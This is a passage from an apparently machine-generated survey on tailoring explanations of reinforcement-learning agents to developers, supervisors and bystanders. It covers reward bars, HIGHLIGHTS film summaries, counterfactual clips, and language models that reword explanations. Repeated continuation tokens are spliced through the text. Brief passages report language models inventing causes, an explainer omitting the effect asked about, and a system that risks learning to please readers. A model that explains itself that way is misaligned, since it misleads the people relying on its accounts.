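A reward bar could mislead the passer-by in the warehouse example. Suppose the robot's −20 penalty applies only when its bumper touches something. The designer calls this part of the reward "collision", and the passer-by takes a small collision bar to mean that the robot keeps its distance from people. But the robot gets no penalty for passing a centimetre from her foot. A causal graph can also mislead users, because its answers omit anything the designer left out. If the StarCraft agent responds to the position of its own workers and the graph has no variable for that, no answer will include it.

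User studies may not catch such errors. Anderson and colleagues graded participants' descriptions against four principles that the agent's designers wanted it to follow, so a participant could score well by working out what the designers intended.

Designers name the reward components, but training determines their predicted values, which can differ from what the designers expected. Juozapaitis and colleagues found such a difference when they decomposed the reward of an agent that lands a spacecraft. Besides the penalty for crashing, the reward included smaller terms to guide learning, such as a penalty for high speed. To the researchers' surprise, these smaller terms governed almost all of the agent's decisions, even near the landing pad, and the crash penalty had hardly any influence. In the Pacman study, the maze contained so many ordinary pills that an agent concentrated on them, although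 each was worth only one point and eating a ghost earned at least 20. The eight participants who noticed the tank's paranoia had also learned something that its designers had not intended.

This reply works well for reward bars, because the agent adds up those same values to choose its action. It is much weaker for Madumal's graph, whose arrows describe how the game works and would be the same for a different agent. CausalXRL falls in between. Its links come from the agent's recorded play, so they can surprise the experts who chose the variables, but Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning.

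Training does not correct a misleading name. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward code, splits it into parts and names them. This saves the designer work, but readers may not understand "collision" the way the code defines it. A designer can check by placing a cardboard figure beside the robot's path and moving it closer. If the collision bar does not change until the bumper touches the figure, the bar needs a different name.

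## End users: short films of how an agent behaves

A film of an agent at work doesn't need names for rewards or variables, so no badly chosen label can mislead the person who watches it. The difficulty is deciding what to show. A warehouse robot spends most of its day driving along empty aisles, and nobody will watch eight hours of that. A policy summary in the form of a film cuts the recording down to a few short clips. (Saulières also counts lists of landmarks that an agent tries to reach as policy summaries, but a film asks less of an end user, who only has to watch.)

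### Choosing the moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the task to making a scouting video of a football player, except that their films should include the agent's failures too. Their algorithm runs the agent many times and scores the importance of every state it passes through:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, so it is large when a wrong move would greatly reduce the expected reward. At the junction, the gap between left and right is only 0.4. Suppose the robot later reaches the ledge of a loading dock, where turning left is worth 5.5, turning right 5.3 and driving straight on −1.5. The gap there is 7. If the film has room for only one of these moments, the algorithm picks the ledge.

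The algorithm fills the film with a fixed number of clips, then replaces the lowest-scoring one whenever it finds a more important state. In the experiments, each film had five clips of 40 steps. Most of each clip led up to the important state, and the last ten steps showed what happened next.

A film made this way can easily consist of five clips of ledges. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the film, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Suppose the film contains the ledge and, as its lowest-scoring clip, a person crossing the aisle. If the robot then reaches a second, more important ledge, with a gap of 7.5, the basic algorithm drops the clip of the person, while the variant drops the clip of the first ledge.

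### Picking the better player

Amir and Amir tested the films on 40 people recruited online. The films showed three agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing a power pill. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants saw films of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better one. Each participant judged three kinds of film, which showed important moments, random clips or the first clips from the agent's play. A second experiment with 48 people added the variant and left out the first clips.

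| Films compared | Participants | Odds of picking the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and opening clips | 40 | 12.1 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips | 40 | 2.4 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS |
| HIGHLIGHTS and random clips | 48 | 3.1 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips | 48 | 5.2 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |

If 60% of people chose the better agent after watching random clips, odds 2.4 times higher would raise that to about 78%. Adding variety helped only with the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

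The opening clips did so badly partly because they misled participants about the easiest pair of agents. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and participants who saw only that part thought it was about to lose.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When the first group compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short film don't know what it has left out.

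### Adding saliency maps, or replacing the film

A film shows what the agent did but not which parts of the screen it was responding to. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tried to show those parts by overlaying a green saliency map on the film. They divided 133 people into four groups, which watched either random clips or clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without the maps.

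The Pac-Man agents were neural networks trained with different rewards. One learned from the ordinary game score, one got points only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants described each agent's strategy, selected up to three objects that mattered most to the agent, and chose the better player from each pair.

The researchers had to change the importance score because the lowest Q-value was often arbitrary. This version of the game has nine joystick moves, some of which do the same thing, and two of the three agents clearly neglected certain moves. The researchers instead used the gap between the best and second-best actions. With this score, the robot's ledge falls from 7 to 0.2, because its two safe turns are worth 5.5 and 5.3. The junction still scores 0.4, so it replaces the ledge in the film. A designer who wants to show people how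 a robot behaves near danger should check which gap the software uses.

| Film | Average score for selecting objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Important clips led to significantly better object scores than random ones, with or without maps, and to significantly better choices of agent when there were no maps. The maps did not significantly improve results in either task. With random clips, the object score fell by half when the researchers added maps, but they tested only for improvements, so they could not tell whether this drop was significant.

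The maps may have helped with one thing, describing the agents' strategies. People who saw important clips with maps wrote somewhat better descriptions than people who saw the clips alone (p = 0.088), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents responded to the area right around Pac-Man. The clips were better than the maps at showing what an agent was trying to get.

Most participants ignored the saliency maps when they explained their answers, and some said the green patches were hard to follow in a moving picture. In pilot tests, some people misread the maps, thinking an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when in fact it had not yet learned what was important. Among the 17 participants with AI training who completed the comparison task, those who saw the maps did better than those who didn't, but with four or five people in each group, this is weak evidence.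 It fits the researchers' suggestion that raw saliency maps are more useful for debugging than for end users.

Combining a film with another explanation can still work, as it did when Septon and colleagues added reward bars. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) concludes from three user studies that interactive presentation was more effective than video. A person who can stop at one picture has time to work out what the bars or patches mean.

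For some questions, a film may not be the best choice. For the thesis *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson collected data on how Ms. Pac-Man agents interacted with the game and built explanations from the data. Each of the 232 participants saw films, the data-based explanations or both. They predicted the agents' next moves, identified risks and the parts of the maze that mattered to the agents, and judged the agents' overall ability. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, though which explanation helped most depended on the context. Participants' trust in their assessments did not directly match their performance, much as with confidence in the earlier Pac-Man study. Pierson, Arendt and colleagues (2024) also address this subject in *Comparing explanations in RL*.

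### What critical moments leave out

A film can give a false picture of an agent even when every frame is accurate. The films that Huber and colleagues made contained 105 of 10,000 recorded steps, about 1%, which the algorithm had picked because they were unusual. Five clips of a robot turning back from a ledge don't show how often it reaches one, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that it spends most of its time near dangerous drops.

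Amir and Amir saw a version of this problem in their own results, where participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, such as a ghost catching Pac-Man. Amir and Amir want films to convey how often each situation arises, so that people don't give such events too much or too little weight. A caption like "about once in 50 trips" might be enough.

The importance score also misses behaviour that doesn't affect the agent's reward. If the robot gets no penalty for passing a centimetre from someone's foot, its Q-values for passing close and for keeping clear will be nearly the same. The film will then leave out these close passes, although the passer-by needs to see them. If a badly trained robot hasn't learned that ledges are dangerous, its film could contain no ledges. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise important states, and suggest combining the scores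 of several agents.

Random clips represent ordinary behaviour more fairly, but they did worse in both groups' Pac-Man studies. Participants in those studies answered questions about an agent's skill and strategy, not about what it does when little is happening, so the results don't show that random clips are worse for a passer-by.

Another approach is to choose clips by several criteria. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compares films based on one criterion with films that include an example for every criterion. Huber and colleagues report that films of this kind helped people identify where an agent spends more time and where it needs more training. These films come closer to showing ordinary behaviour, although someone still has to decide in advance which criteria are interesting.

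### Asking for a clip, and seeing the alternative

Viewers can also choose clips themselves with ASQ-IT, a tool from 2023, by describing how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. The software translates the description into a logical formula about the order of events, then searches recordings of the agent for matching stretches. The passer-by could ask for clips that begin with a person in the aisle and end with the robot on the other side of them. The results would include uneventful passes that no importance score would select. In its developers' tests, lay people could write such requests, and the tool helped them spot faulty behaviour.

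Searching brings back the need for names, because somebody has to define "person in the aisle" before the software can look for it. People also have to think of the right thing to search for. A summary chosen by an algorithm can show them a situation they had not imagined, so it makes sense to offer the summary first and the search afterwards.

A clip of a robot turning away from a ledge doesn't show what it was avoiding. Researchers have therefore made counterfactual clips, which show the outcome of the chosen action beside the outcome of a different one. The software returns a simulated agent to the moment of decision, makes it take the other action, and then lets it follow its own policy. If a robot went left at a junction, one clip would show that, and the other would show it going right and then continuing as it normally would.

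This procedure follows the definition of a Q-value, so the second clip shows one of the possible futures summarized by the robot's Q-value of 5.8 for turning right. That future may not be typical. If turning right leads to a collision in one trip in forty, a single clip will probably show a safe trip. The method also needs a simulator, which a warehouse may have for its robots but a hospital does not have for its patients.

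### Judging whether an update has helped

End users often have to judge a change, such as when the warehouse installs new software and the supervisor must decide whether to keep it. An ordinary summary of each agent may not help much. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that the same states are likely to be important for both agents. If the agents also act alike in those states, their films will look alike, even if one agent is much better overall. The paper instead proposes finding states where the agents would choose different actions and showing side by side how each continues.

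Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested a similar idea on people whose corrections had helped determine the update. Their agent moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and participants knew how many points everything was worth. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected its moves. The software then offered as the update whichever of a small set of pre-trained policies best matched the corrections so far.

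The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group was only told that the agent had changed, and had to accept the new version. The other three groups watched the old and new versions side by side, then chose between them. One of these groups saw the board they had just corrected, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board on which the two versions' scores differed most.

Corrections often made the agent worse. In the group without a choice, the update improved the agent's average score over 18 boards only 65% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected judged the effect on that board well, but recognised only 42.0% of the updates that made the agent worse overall. People who saw the board with the biggest difference recognised 72.7%. The p-value of 0.0002 is probably too small, because the test seems to have counted each choice separately although every person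 made several, but a gap of 30 percentage points is still hard to dismiss.

Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this. The three groups that saw films were about equally satisfied with them, and people who saw their own board rated their film higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A designer who relied on the ratings could easily have picked the film whose viewers let more harmful updates through.

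The software found the board with the biggest difference by calculating both versions' scores with the same points that determined the right answer, so it could have told participants which version was better. A real robot may not have a written reward that captures what its supervisor wants, in which case the software would need another way to find revealing differences.

Showing the board with the biggest difference can also mislead users. Suppose a new version scores 5 points more on one board and 1 point less on each of the other 17. Its average score falls by about 0.7 points, but the film would show the one board where it improved. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining this kind of film with one of the board that the user corrected. Adding a few random boards would help with this problem.

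Side-by-side displays also leave the viewer to make the comparison. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a related result for teams of agents, using diagrams instead of films. People were better at answering questions about how the agents coordinated when they had a summary designed to show cooperation than when they had a separate graph for each agent, and they took about the same time with both.

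### Teaching with wrong routes

All these films leave viewers to work out the agent's policy by watching. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) instead tried to teach people robots' policies the way maths teachers sometimes teach pupils, by showing them a wrong solution and asking them to find the mistake.

In the study, 39 participants learned how two simulated robots choose their routes. One robot delivered packages and lost points for driving through mud. The other could pick up a skateboard to lose fewer points per step. After watching correct routes, two groups predicted the robot's route on new maps, and one of them also explained its predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and then gave the right one. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes from an earlier study, such as cutting through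 mud when a detour would have lost fewer points. Everyone who made a mistake saw the correct route afterwards.

Participants took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 returned for another 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The wrong routes did not lead to significantly better predictions in either test, and participants did not find them more informative. Narayan nevertheless suggests that wrong routes and written explanations help people remember a policy, because both of those groups improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for the number of correct routes). With about ten people in each group at the second test, the study could also have been too small to detect a useful effect.

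Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about the robot's penalties, for example whether a detour was worse than mud. They generally predicted its routes better than people who copied earlier examples or restated the task. They may already have been better at puzzles, and Narayan did not test whether the others would improve if taught to reason the same way.

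## Language models that rewrite one explanation for several readers

Reward bars, films and lessons built on wrong routes each took researchers a lot of work, and each suited only some readers. A large language model can reword a text in seconds, so several groups now use an ordinary explanation tool to compute facts about the agent, then have a language model put those facts into words for a particular reader.

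For the warehouse robot, the facts could be its decomposed Q-values, which favoured left for delivery and battery, and right for avoiding collisions. A developer could get the numbers, and the shift supervisor could get a sentence about speed and risk. The passer-by could read that, to save time, the robot sometimes accepts a higher risk of bumping into something.

If the model told the supervisor that the left aisle was "busier", it would be making that up, because the numbers don't show what causes the collision risk. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that language models can distort a faithful explanation by over-interpreting it, leaving things out or inventing causes.

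### Does better wording help?

The best evidence that the second stage is worth having comes from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They trained a decision tree to copy an agent's policy, found the branch that led to the agent's current action, and gave that branch to a language model with a description of the task. The agents were two simulated rescue workers, a medic who treats victims and an engineer who clears rubble.

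Twenty-nine participants predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times higher with the language model's text than with no explanation. If half the predictions were correct without an explanation, that would raise the share to 80%. The odds were about 18 times higher with the language model's text than with a fixed template that wrote out the rules of the same branch. Both texts gave the same facts, so the difference came from the wording. The ratios also suggest that people did worse with the template's text than with no explanation.

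### A question about four water tanks

*TalkToAgent* applies the two-stage design to an industrial control problem. Water runs from two upper tanks into two lower ones, and an agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the lower tanks at target levels. Each pump affects more than one tank, so correcting one level can disturb the other. After a target changes, a level sometimes moves away from it at first.

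Suppose a process engineer asks why the agent doesn't do the opposite for 200 seconds, to stop the level in tank 1 from moving the wrong way. The system handles the question in four steps:

1. A language model called the Coordinator chooses a tool. Some tools rank the inputs by importance, some show the rewards the agent expects, and some compare what happened with an alternative. Here it picks a comparison, and fills in the time interval and a number $\alpha$ that stands for "opposite".
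2. The tool calculates the alternative voltages as $a_t^{\text{new}} = a_0 + \alpha\,(a_t - a_0)$, where $a_0$ is the voltage at the start. With $\alpha = -1$, if the agent raised a pump from 4 volts to 6, the alternative lowers it to 2.
3. A simulator runs the tanks with the alternative voltages, and the software plots the levels and rewards beside the real ones.
4. Another language model, the Explainer, receives the plots and a description of the tanks, and writes a short answer.

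The researchers tested the first step on 90 questions they had written. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of tool 97.5% of the time, and most of its mistakes were on requests that more than one tool could have handled.

Some of the engineer's questions need new code, such as what a simple on-off controller would have done. One model writes the controller, a second checks whether the simulated run does what the engineer asked, and a third suggests repairs. The process allows up to ten attempts.

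No model checks the Explainer's answer, and its answer to the question about tank 1 was incomplete. The researchers read the plots as showing that the opposite voltages immediately eased the wrong-way movement in tank 1, but made it worse in tank 2 and harmed control overall. The full answer they print tells the engineer that the opposite voltages made the wrong-way movement worse and pushed both levels further off target. It leaves out the improvement in tank 1, which is the effect she had asked about.

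The first stage can also fail. The researchers found and corrected an error in their importance tool, which slightly changed one of the answers. An engineer could not detect such an error by reading a fluent answer.

The evaluation involved no engineers, and the system writes for only one kind of reader. Users can choose the question and the length of the answer, but little else.

### Modelling the reader's attention

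*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, which writes explanations for AI experts, domain experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. COMPASS explains the output of a planner, a program that searches for a good plan, rather than a policy that an agent learned by trial and error. This is easier because the plan's steps, cost and chance of success are already written down, and nobody has to work out what a neural network is doing.

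In the main COMPASS example, three robots and a human worker have to prepare foundations, install wiring and plumbing, and finish rooms on a building site. The planner looks for low-cost plans with at least a 95% chance of success. COMPASS then fills in three blanks in its instructions to a language model: the level of detail (long or short), the tone (technical or casual) and the format (steps, bullet points or a paragraph).

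To choose, it uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the state is hidden. The hidden part here is the reader's attention and understanding. COMPASS receives only a prediction of each, such as "low attention", together with the probability that the prediction is wrong. It picks the options with the highest expected value, where the value of an option is

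$$u = 5 + 15\,\kappa\, r^{0.88}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{accepted} + 1}{\text{accepted} + \text{rejected} + 2}$$

Here $r$ estimates how often readers of this type accept explanations written with that option. The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if the option suits the reader's current state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it does not.

In a worked scenario, AI experts have accepted 29 explanations in paragraph form and rejected 8, so $r$ is 0.77 and, with $\kappa$ set to 1, the value is 16.9. After more feedback, the totals are 34 accepted and 57 rejected, which lowers $r$ to 0.38 and the value to 11.3, and COMPASS switches to a list of steps. At the end of a long day, a prediction of low attention makes it switch again, to a short text with bullet points.

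Vázquez and colleagues made up this scenario to demonstrate the method. They did not build the part that predicts attention and understanding, and they assume a designer can get it elsewhere. The formula also rewards acceptance, so COMPASS risks learning to please its readers, a risk that Dazeley and colleagues described.

### What the 32 participants rated

The researchers used every combination of reader, detail, tone and format to generate 36 explanations for the building site and 36 for a farm. They then surveyed 32 people: 15 AI experts, 4 domain experts and 13 non-experts. Each person rated the detail, tone and format of an explanation, chose the settings they preferred, and rated a second version written with those settings.

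For the building site, AI experts raised 21 of their 45 ratings and lowered 10, while non-experts raised 16 of 39 and lowered 13. The four domain experts raised 3 of 12 and lowered 7. For the farm, AI experts and non-experts again raised more ratings than they lowered, while the domain experts raised 4 and lowered 5. These changes are small given that the participants had just chosen the settings themselves.

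The survey did not test the model of hidden attention, because the second version was based on what people had asked for and not on what the model predicted about their state of mind. People also did not always perceive the settings as the researchers intended. Only 7 of the 19 people who read a long explanation of the building plan described it as detailed.

Most participants said the second version helped them understand the plan better, but nobody tested whether it did. This is common in the field. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes earlier studies of explanations worded by language models that measured ease of use or how convincing the text was, but did not ask people how well they felt they understood.

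### Recognising whom a text is for

Five other people, all academics with a background in computer science, read the 72 explanations and said which type of reader each one was for. Random guessing among the three types would be right a third of the time.

| Intended reader | Building site | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 44.0% | 90% |
| Domain expert | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-expert | 36.7% | 23.3% |
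| Overall, as reported | 49.8% | 62.4% |

(Each type had the same number of texts, so the overall figures should be 45.2% and 56.7%. The reported ones may leave out some of the "unsure" answers.)

The five did better than chance overall, but in the farm case they recognised texts for non-experts less often than they would have by guessing. Vázquez and colleagues suggest this was because technical terms from the planner, such as "Pareto optimality", remained in the explanations. Such terms can make an explanation hard for non-experts to follow even if its tone is casual.

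Even a score of 100% would not show that the explanations worked. A computer scientist can recognize that a text full of analogies is meant for beginners without knowing whether a beginner could use it to tell which robot will do the plumbing. None of the five worked in finance, so they also could not judge from experience what a finance manager needs.

### Explaining the game instead of the agent

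A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people usually behave in rescues and games, so it can write a sensible reason for an action without using any information about the agent that took it.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues designed a test that exposes this. Some of their rescue workers cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. The researchers picked moments when both kinds would make the same move and asked GPT-4 to explain it. They knew the true reason because they had written both policies by hand.

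For agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 18 of 20 cases when it had the branch of the decision tree. It identified the strategy in no cases when it had only the task description or when it had examples of the agent's observations and actions. Without the branch, it tended to explain the move as part of a rescue, as people would expect of a rescue worker. The results were similar for agents that walked a fixed route and ignored victims and rubble. About 80% of GPT-4's explanations recognised this behaviour with the branch, and almost none did without it.

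Even with the branch, GPT-4 named the exploring agent's immediate goal in only 7 of the 20 cases. If the policy were a trained neural network, the branch would describe only a copy of it.

The 29 participants marked what they thought was wrong in an explanation, but their marks had no significant relationship with the actual errors. In interviews, some said they had preferred an explanation that did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent.

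In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) disguised a well-known game, Lunar Lander, to try to tell whether language models' explanations came from memory or from the evidence provided. In the game, an agent fires small engines to land a spacecraft. The researchers collected 44 failed landings and asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain each one from the last stretch of recorded states, actions and rewards. They then removed every mention of the game, reversed the order of the numbers describing each state, and asked again.

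When Lunar Lander was disguised, explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct but scored the same or better for helpfulness and conciseness. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct. This fits the idea that the first two models had relied partly on prior knowledge of Lunar Lander, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the recording.

This evidence is weaker than that from the test with the rescue workers. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 did the scoring, including for its own explanations. The name of a game can also help with interpretation rather than recall, because a person who knows that the numbers describe a spacecraft near the ground will understand them better. The researchers also acknowledge that a model might recognise the game despite the disguise.

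### Turning the text back into rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, avoid invented reasons by limiting the language model to a very small task. One of their agents tilts the antennas of mobile phone masts. If an operator asks when it will tilt an antenna upwards, the language model only translates the question into a database query, which retrieves recorded situations where the agent did so.

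A separate program replaces the numbers with levels such as "low" or "medium", groups similar situations and finds what the common ones in each group share. A template then writes the answer as a list of conditions. The researchers also tried three language models for this last step, but they left out some information and made mistakes in describing the rest.

Because the answer is a list of conditions, software can turn it back into rules and test them. One test counts how often the rules produce the action that the agent chose in the recordings. In another, the researchers run the rules in place of the agent and measure the reward.

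The results show that matching the agent's actions and earning reward are different qualities. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the rules matched the agent about 73% of the time but earned only 17% of the highest reward, since a few wrong moves at critical moments are enough to drop the pole. For the antennas, rules that matched 80.2% of the agent's actions earned a reward of 0.505 per step. Simpler rules earned 0.544, close to the agent's own 0.554, but they explain the agent less well because they matched only 70.4% of its actions.

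The more faithful antenna rules contained about 20 sets of conditions, each with levels for several measurements. A telecoms engineer might work through them, but an end user would not. Terra and colleagues did not test the texts on either group. The people in the rescue study had trouble with rules written out by a template, so this kind of fidelity may make explanations much harder to read.

### Prompting, tree search and fine-tuning

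When a language model writes the explanation, a designer can try to make it reason more carefully. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of doing this in CartPole and Lunar Lander. Each model received the state, the action and a list of how much each input had contributed to the agent's choice.

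The first method was plain prompting with instructions to reason step by step. The second was a tree search, in which a model criticises its explanation, rewrites it, scores the new version and continues from the most promising ones. The third was fine-tuning, or further training, on 500 example explanations per game. The researchers gave each explanation up to two points for soundness, meaning that it described the effect of the action correctly and linked it to the agent's goal. The averages for Lunar Lander were as follows:

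| Language model | Prompting | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Tree search worked best for GPT-4o and fine-tuning for the two smaller models. Much of the benefit of tree search depended on the scoring. Llama 70B rose from 1.22 to 1.90 when a stronger model scored the versions, but barely improved when the stronger model only wrote the criticism. The early reasoning model o1-preview needed no help, so plain prompting is probably enough for current models in games as simple as these.

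Belouadah and colleagues also scored fidelity, and those scores were within 0.15 points of the ones in the table. They gave full marks to an explanation if it was sound and mentioned the inputs at the top of the list, so an explanation could get full marks for fidelity even if the list was wrong about the agent.

More troublingly, an explanation gets a soundness score of zero if it contradicts the agent's goal, for example by stating that the agent pushes left to move away from the landing pad. But a badly trained agent might do exactly that, and a developer needs to know. An explanation that made the mistake seem reasonable would score higher than one that reported it accurately.

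Language models were also unreliable judges of these texts. Three models voted on each explanation, and together they identified only 66% of those that people had marked as unsound and one of the 12 marked as partly sound. They tended to give full marks to a fluent text with a few correct statements, even if the rest was vague.

### How each system checks its text

A language model can still be a useful checker if its task is specific enough. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that explains the predictions of disease-risk classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents, to clinicians, patients and data scientists. Each case has a card with the prediction, how much each input contributed to it, and the claims the text must not make, such as advice on treatment. The system uses the same card for all three readers and cannot change it. One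 model plans the text, a second writes it, and a third compares it with the card and can send it back up to twice.

In one case, the draft explanation for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction, although the card showed both as factors against that prediction. The reviewing model flagged the error for correction.

| System | What it or its developers check | What remains unchecked |
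|---|---|---|
| *TalkToAgent* | Whether new code runs and does what the user asked | The wording of the answer |
| COMPASS | The file sent to the planner, and whether readers accept the text | Whether the text matches the plan |
| Terra and colleagues | Whether rules rebuilt from the text match the agent's recorded actions | Whether anyone understands the text |
| Musicco and colleagues | Whether the text matches the card and suits its reader | Whether the card is right about the classifier |

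Only Terra and colleagues compare the text with the agent's behaviour. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead use the agent's behaviour during training, when they apply reinforcement learning to the language model that writes the explanations. People and language models predicted the agent's real decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those produced by other training methods. However, an explanation can help readers predict a decision correctly and still give the wrong reason for it.

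### One set of facts or several?

Basing every explanation on one set of facts helps when readers need to talk to each other. After a collision in the warehouse, the developer, the supervisor and the injured passer-by may each have read an explanation of the same left turn. If three separate tools had written these, the accounts could conflict, and nobody would know whether the robot or the tools were to blame. With shared facts, a reviewer can check all three texts against the same record. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends this arrangement and says the record should preserve assumptions and disagreements as well as results.

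Because all three texts rewrite the same explanation, an error in an importance tool, like the one in the four-tank study, would reach every reader, and the agreement between the texts would make it look more credible. Separate methods can at least reveal a problem when their results differ.

Rewriting an explanation can also leave a reader without the facts they need. The robot's decomposed Q-values don't show whether it will stop if the passer-by steps out, and rewording can't add that information. *ProfileXAI* (2025) selects an explanation method as well as adapting the detail and style for machine learning experts, domain experts and non-technical users. The best way to generate the wording may also depend on the reader. Musicco and colleagues' system produced the preferred texts for clinicians and patients, but a single prompt that named the audience did better for data scientists.

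The better design is probably a shared record that holds more than any one reader will see. The robot's record could include its Q-values, usual routes and measured stopping distance, along with the tool or test that produced each entry. A language model could then select from the record as well as reword it, and it could leave out the Q-values for the passer-by without harm. Somebody would still have to measure the stopping distance, and the developer, who already has the Q-values, may not think to do it.

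## How to match an explanation to its reader, and how to test the match

A developer who measures the robot's stopping distance for the passer-by has to know what the passer-by will use it for, and can't learn that from the label "end user". Researchers have therefore looked for more exact ways to describe readers, and for ways to test whether an explanation suits its reader.

### Why job titles are a poor guide

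*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) argues that job titles mix up what people know with what they want from a system. Some schemes class both doctors and patients as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, although they probably need different explanations. An auditor may want the detailed view of single cases that such schemes reserve for developers, but know much less about machine learning than developers do. Ranking people from novice to expert doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out what they have learned from their own lives and work.

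Suresh and colleagues instead describe people by the kind of knowledge they have and what it is about. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the domain or the wider setting. The shift supervisor may never have studied machine learning, but may know from using a voice assistant that such systems make odd mistakes. The supervisor may also know from years on the warehouse floor that drivers leave pallets in aisle seven on Fridays. An explanation could build on both kinds of knowledge.

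They treat what people want as a separate matter, and list seven objectives:

- to repair or improve the system
- to check that it complies with rules
- to decide how to act on its output
- to justify that action to somebody else
- to find out how it uses personal data
- to learn about the domain
- to contest a decision

Any reader can have any of these goals. If the robot runs over a worker's foot, the worker may want to contest the company's account of the accident, and may also be the first to notice a fault that the developer should repair.

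For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI systems, 16 of whom had held more than one role. Some roles shared needs. Lawyers, contracting officers and policymakers, for instance, all needed an account of the system's biases and limits. Only three people said outright that they wanted to know how the AI worked, and several said they didn't care or didn't need to know. Many preferred to change the inputs and watch what happened, or to ask an engineer they trusted.

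All 18 interviewees were mid-career or senior professionals with postgraduate degrees, so the interviews provide little evidence about patients or passers-by. Hoffman and colleagues also ended up listing explanation needs by role, in a "playbook" for developers. A job title is still a convenient starting point, as long as the designer then asks what the person is trying to do.

### Six criteria

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, add the time a person can spend on an explanation to this description of the reader. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, stress actionability, an explanation's ability to change what people do. Together with fidelity, these ideas give six criteria. They have no standard measures, but a designer can turn each one into something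 to count or time.

| Criterion | Definition | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The decision the explanation should help with | How often people decide correctly with the explanation and without it |
| Knowledge of the domain | What the reader knows about the work the agent does | Answers to questions about the work alone |
| Knowledge of machine learning | What the reader knows about how agents learn and choose | A short quiz, for example on what a Q-value is |
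| Time available | How long the reader has before deciding | That time, compared with the time people take to reach a correct answer |
| Fidelity needed | How closely the explanation must match the agent's behaviour for this purpose | How often it gives the agent's real action in situations this reader will meet, with dangerous errors counted separately |
| Power to act | Whether the reader can do anything with the answer | How often the explanation leads people to a better choice among the actions open to them |

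Readers with very different jobs can be similar by these criteria. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a person preventing medical errors at the bedside and a person checking social media posts for bad language may need similar explanations, since both must decide a single case quickly. A scientist studying a large biological data set, by contrast, may have days.

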